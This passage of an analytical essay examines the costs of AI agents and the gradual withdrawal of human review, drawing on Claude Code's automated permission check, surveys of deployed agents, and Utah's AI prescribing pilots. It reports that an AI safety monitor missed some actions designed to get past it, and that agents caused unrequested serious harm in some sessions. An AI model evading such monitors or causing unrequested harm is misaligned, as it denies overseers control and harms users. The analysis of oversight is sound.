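Still, if the example's prices applied at OpenAI, the improvement would have made agents worth using. In March they would have lost money on both groups of tasks, because their success rates were below the 32% needed to break even. By October they would have saved money on both, though only just on the longer ones. The type of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which works out at about $60 per hour of human work replaced. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing software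 to run models, which works out at $190 per hour, more than a person would cost.

Review probably takes more than the assumed 20% of the time for such work. OpenAI found that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, so somebody has to read it closely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If review took 40% of the time, the 40-hour task would cost about $6,600 even with a 35-hour horizon, and the person would again be cheaper.

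METR is trying to close this gap. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it. Agents are weakest in some of the work that costs most to review, because a firm can check code cheaply by running tests but needs an expert to judge a proposed research project.

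### Whether agents are becoming more expensive

Every row in the table assumes the same price per model call. If each improvement in ability takes much more computing, the costs in the newer rows are too low. Ord raised this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. He compared record time horizons set with huge amounts of computing to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

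Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of running it on a task at its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), divided by the time the task takes a person. If it costs $40 to run an agent on a task that takes a person two hours, the agent's hourly cost is $20. Agents don't become less competitive as long as the cost per task grows no faster than the horizon.

Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows with the money spent on a task. He didn't use METR's total spending because METR often keeps an agent running long after the results have stopped improving. On the chart, extra spending brings increasing returns at first and almost none later. For each agent, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly rate is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

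At their cheapest, AI agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. But they cost far more near the limit of the task lengths they could handle. GPT-5's rate rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, nearly three times the human rate. Agents that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest and near their limits. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

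Ord cautions that the chart covered only a handful of models and that METR may have overestimated OpenAI's prices. He also did not plot hourly cost against release date, so a pattern among models with different time horizons is only indirect evidence of a change over time.

Whether costs are rising also depends on whether one tracks the longest task that any agent can do or the price of a particular task. In an invented example, one model does two-hour tasks for $40, and a model released a year later does eight-hour tasks for $400 and two-hour tasks for $10. On Ord's measure, which follows the longest tasks, the hourly cost has risen from $20 to $50, but a firm with a steady supply of two-hour tasks now pays three quarters less. Even for the eight-hour task, a person charging $150 an hour would cost $1,200, three times as much as the newer model.

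Ord's measure is better for predicting when firms will be able to afford the most ambitious agents. For ordinary work such as refunds, the price of a fixed task matters more, and the fall in token prices since June suggests that this price has been dropping quickly. Routine work could keep getting cheaper while work at the edge of what AI can do stays expensive.

In July, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models then worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 for each run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0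 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise, while Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%.

This is one contest, with a very uncertain estimate of what human work costs and no results for the newest models. But it doesn't score work simply as success or failure, and like the earlier table, it suggests that agents are good value on small budgets and people are better value on large ones.

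### The savings from automating review

Running cost therefore favours bounded tasks, at least where a job is longer than the agent can reliably manage. Spending limits also favour them. At $17.60 per hour of work, Apple's planned limit of $100 a day would pay for less than six hours' worth, so an employee couldn't leave an agent to pursue an open-ended goal for long. If the price per call halved, the same limit would pay for more than eleven hours' worth.

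The case for human review is weaker, because review is the larger part of the cost. On the 40-hour task with a 12-hour horizon, the agent needs five attempts on average, and a person has to spend eight hours reviewing each one, at $1,200 per review. The total is $9,500, which is more than the firm would pay a person to do the task. If an automated test rejects every failed attempt before the reviewer sees it, the firm pays for one review instead of five, the total falls to $4,700, and the agent becomes the cheaper choice. A firm that wants to use agents for long tasks therefore has a strong reason to buy such a test, even if it doesn't want to remove the human reviewer.

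Whether the firm then keeps the final review depends on how many failures the test misses. If the agent gets 20 of 100 attempts right and the test catches nine in ten failures, the test passes the 20 successes along with 8 of the 80 failures. About 29% of the work that reaches the reviewer is therefore wrong, and the $1,200 review is worth paying for if each mistake would cost the firm more than about $4,200.

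With a 35-hour horizon, only about 10% of the work that passes the same test is wrong, and a mistake has to cost the firm about $11,700 for the review to be worthwhile.

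## What happens to human review as AI systems improve

In a survey of people who build AI agents, 68% of the agents that already had real users took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of these agents, another AI model judged the output of 52%, and 39% had both kinds of check. The figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people between April and November 2025. They cover the 86 survey responses about agents in full production or in a pilot.

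The teams' reasons were mostly practical. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top-ranked challenge for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, an agent might plan the same job differently each time, and long runs caused delays.

The teams also found it hard to tell whether their agents' work was right. A programmer can test code within minutes, but one team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and its mistakes may appear only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. The agent looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, all in a fixed sequence. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed sequences. Another team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only write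 a report, so an engineer has to make any change.

Waiting for a person was less of a problem for these firms than you would expect from Branwen's argument about speed. About two thirds of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. Only five needed an immediate answer, for example because the agent was talking to a customer by phone.

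The percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and only 31 answered the one about human checking, so even with a random sample, the true figure for checking could be between about 57% and 86%. The sample also wasn't random, since Pan and colleagues recruited people through conferences, an online course and their professional networks. Pilots probably also get more supervision than established products, and agents can now handle much longer tasks than they could when the study ended.

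Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. Their evidence supports this for some jobs more than others. If a firm limits an agent to ten steps because its plans are erratic, a better model removes the reason for the limit. But an insurer may still want an expert to review a request first, because its losses won't appear any sooner with a better model.

"Human review" also covers several arrangements, and one can disappear while the others remain:

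| Form of oversight | At the online shop | Trend in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | An employee approves every refund before the system pays it | Shrinking, fastest in programming |
| Review of plans and results | A manager sets the refund policy, and an employee audits what the system paid | Persisting, but often with less attention to each result |
| Power to stop | An employee can switch the system off | Persisting, though often with nobody watching |
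| Legal responsibility | The shop has to compensate a customer it has wronged | Persisting, but sometimes hard to enforce |

### From approving to watching

The best evidence of how people change their supervision with experience comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before acting by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

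Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was therefore an unusually heavy user, and may have been keener on automation from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

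An interruption also does not necessarily prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People were evidently paying attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well. They also interrupted rarely relative to how much the agent did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude takes about ten actions per turn, so an interruption in 9% of turns is roughly one for every 110 actions.

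People gave the agent more freedom even without a better model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were becoming more comfortable with the agent or giving it bigger jobs. A firm could therefore reduce review because its staff have got used to a system, even if errors have not become less common.

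Anthropic also studied companies that build products on its models. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. These figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions mislabeled some as having human involvement. But people may check the finished work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

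Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, which helps explain why customers tolerate so much autonomy: a mistake that someone can undo usually does less harm. Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company would benefit from such a policy, but its argument is similar to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell agents.

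### Automated approval in Claude Code

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans would by default no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. On October 22, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Large companies initially had to opt in, and Anthropic planned to make it their default later.

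Users had been approving 97% of the permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they were willing to disagree when the question seemed worth their time.

By June 2026, 62% of users had already turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. For these users, the new system could add a check where there had been none. It also ignores standing permissions that would allow almost any command.

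To compare the automated check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

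Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out every combination:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a firm already has the automated check, keeping human approval as well would catch six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%, and raise the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Without the check, the person would have stopped 143 dangerous commands. Human approval therefore prevents about 1/24 as many dangerous commands once the check is in place, while each approval takes the person as much time as before.

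The invented example in the first section assumed that a reviewer would catch 90% of errors, and that an automated check would leave half of the errors for the reviewer to find. In this test, the reviewer caught a far smaller share, and the check left far fewer to find. Even a firm that bore the whole cost of every failure would have had little reason to keep paying for this kind of approval.

Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, and it designed the comparison. Its models are more useful when they can run longer unsupervised, and teams using the new mode completed about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, and might have looked more carefully at a command if it could have deleted their own company's database. But the decline over a session is what one would expect of anyone who answers the same question dozens of times a day.

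Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. This evidence is weaker because users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

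In tests by Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of actions designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Because the check is also an AI system, it may miss some of the same problems the agent misses. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude is making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on.

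The product also automatically goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress. This uses much less human attention, because the user sees requests only in sessions where something may be wrong.

Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code users for the computing the check uses. Those users can't save money by turning it off, as they might with a monitor they had to pay for.

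### Plans and finished work

People still make most of the decisions about what an agent should do. In a June study, Anthropic used AI to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

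Firms have a commercial reason to keep a knowledgeable person in this role. When the user appeared to be a novice in the subject, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests. For users with at least intermediate knowledge, it was 28% to 33%. The researchers compared sessions with similar work, value and dates, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways. Most of the benefit came from competence rather than deep expertise, so a firm might not need its most expensive specialists.

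The same pattern appears at Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But steering is much looser supervision than checking, because an engineer who describes a change and never reads the code has still steered it.

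Some firms that have stopped approving their agents' actions still review the results. Anthropic gives Adobe and Nuro as examples. Adobe's agents build and verify web pages, then pass the finished changes to engineers. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and leave changes for people to review in the morning. Reviewing at this stage takes less work because the person looks at one result instead of hundreds of steps. But it suits only work that hasn't been released yet, such as a code change that a programmer can still reject, and not actions like issuing a refund, which a shop can't easily take back.

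Reviewers may have less time for each result as agents produce more. If a team completes 25% more changes but has the same hours for review, each change gets 20% less review time. The firm can still truthfully say that a person reviews everything, even as the reviews become less likely to find a mistake.

### Whether agents have become reliable enough

Firms could review agents' work less with little risk if agents were consistently right or could predict when they were likely to be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on these and other aspects of reliability. The most recent models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over 24 months, reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much more.

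One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, it is

*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers then average the scores over all the tasks. Two agents can both get 90% of their work right and still score differently. One that always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten scores 1, while one with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64.

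These agents need different kinds of review. A firm can learn which ten tasks the consistent agent fails on and give them to a person. The other agent might fail on any task, so the firm has to check everything, accept the errors or find some other warning sign. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach the same task.

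An agent's own confidence could be such a warning sign. In recent models, stated confidence has come closer to the actual success rate, but selective review also requires confidence that distinguishes successes from failures. If an agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't tell from its confidence which fifth of its work is wrong. The ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved in a customer-service test, but not in a test of more open-ended tasks that involved browsing the web and using files.

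The customer-service results are especially relevant to the online shop, because the test includes issuing refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. But wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, so a spending limit would still be useful even if nobody approved each payment. The test had only 26 tasks and used simulated customers, so it can't show how often a real shop would lose money.

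Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if somebody approves its work first, but unacceptable on its own. They think this is why programming assistants became popular despite their errors. If they are right, the commercial success of a supervised agent is poor evidence that its owner can safely remove the supervisor.

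### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah has tried to decide in advance when doctors can stop checking an AI system. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the service covers 190 common medicines, excludes pain drugs and charges $4 per renewal. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds, so the company would find it hard to make money if a doctor checked every request.

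The plan has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals afterwards, and in the third, the system works alone except when it refers a case to a doctor. Accounts differ on when each phase ends. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that the first phase covers 250 patients and the second another 1,000, while Becker's reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) assured the state's medical licensing board in April that the company would have to show consistent safety before moving to the second phase.

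The results from the first five months suggest that the doctors' review was useful. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of the referrals unnecessary. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back and 87 referrals that a doctor considered unnecessary.

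Not all of those 65 renewals would have harmed someone, and doctors also disagree with one another. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase after these results came out, so the state had not yet let the company reduce the checks. Doctronic's own doctors had supplied the assessments, and the state began an independent review.

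Later figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that journalists obtained from the state, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. The company says its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events.

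A phase of 250 cases is also too small to rule out rare harm. If there are no serious failures in 250 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 cases without a serious failure, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or about 24 serious failures in 10,000 renewals. The phases can show that the system usually works, but not that it is as safe as a doctor.

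Utah has since approved a similar arrangement for new prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions in weekly batches after they go out. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

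A doctor who checks a 10% sample of prescriptions is likely to find common faults but miss rare ones. If ten prescriptions in a month are faulty, the doctor has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them, but if only one is faulty, the chance is 10%. Even when the doctor catches a fault, the patient may already have been using the wrong cream for weeks. That may be acceptable for acne treatments, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be much less acceptable for heart medicine.

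These stages are a compromise between continuing review unchanged and stopping it all at once, as mostly happened in *Counting the Bandages*. But the regulator required them. Two other companies that were approved in October, one for prescription refills and one for physical therapy, also need the regulator's written permission before they reduce human oversight.

Cases where somebody restored review after a failure are harder to find. After the medical licensing board protested about Doctronic, Utah removed two drugs from the list but kept the programme. The board also got a doctor of its choice to oversee the reviews at Nolla. The clearest case is still Waymo's, where the California ban requires a trained specialist behind the wheel for freeway tests. That requirement also came from a regulator. Firms may restore checks without announcing it, so the public record probably understates how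 often this happens.

### The power to stop an agent

We should expect firms to keep the power to stop a system long after they no longer approve its actions, because an off switch costs almost nothing until somebody uses it, while an approver has to be paid for time spent on every task. Some of the largest firms have promised to keep this power.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement matters commercially because Microsoft would lose some work in exchange for control.

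Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that firms should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). Corporate customers have good reason to want this, since they already limit what any one employee can do.

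So far the code is a statement of intent. Microsoft had not used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A better test will be whether Microsoft keeps the same ranking of priorities if a competitor's less obedient model finishes more tasks.

The power to stop a system also helps little unless somebody notices a problem in time. Suppose a fault makes the shop's system pay ten wrong refunds of $40 every minute. If an employee notices and stops it after 45 minutes, the shop has already paid out $18,000. An automatic limit of $2,000 would stop it after five minutes, even with nobody watching. An agent that works overnight, as Nuro's do, may have no one awake to interrupt it, so automatic limits have to be the main safeguard.

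### Who remains responsible

A firm remains legally responsible after it removes the human reviewer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring its system and leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy. Either party can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

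A patient may still find it harder to get compensation than after a doctor's mistake. An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, found that Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, limit damages and require individual arbitration. Responsibility could also be divided among the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. In October the state approved a prescription refill service run by August AI, for which it said it had added clearer liability provisions and third-party evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

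Directors and managers owe their company a legal duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own, and a duty of care, which means making decisions carefully. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that these duties would matter less in a business run completely by AI, because they govern human discretion and little of it would remain. A manager would come to resemble a trustee, whose main job is to protect property, and the law would focus more on how well they did that than on their business judgment.

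Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payment without human involvement. The owners might even have a machine do the general monitoring expected of a manager. But Fagan points out that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody can specify beforehand. His argument therefore applies first to simple, separate operations, and much less to the company that owns them.

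Ngo asks why a firm would keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's decisions. One reason today is that a person is legally expected to answer for those decisions. If Fagan is right, this reason would weaken as automation spreads, though somebody would still have to protect the company's assets and could be at fault for failing to.

Legal responsibility also requires an owner people can find. Fagan imagines that the newsletter's ownership records disappear while the software goes on publishing and collecting payments. Such a system could undercut competitors because it would pay no tax, and its victims would have nobody to sue. He proposes that the first person to take control of the system should become its owner, with a bounty if it wouldn't otherwise be worth owning.
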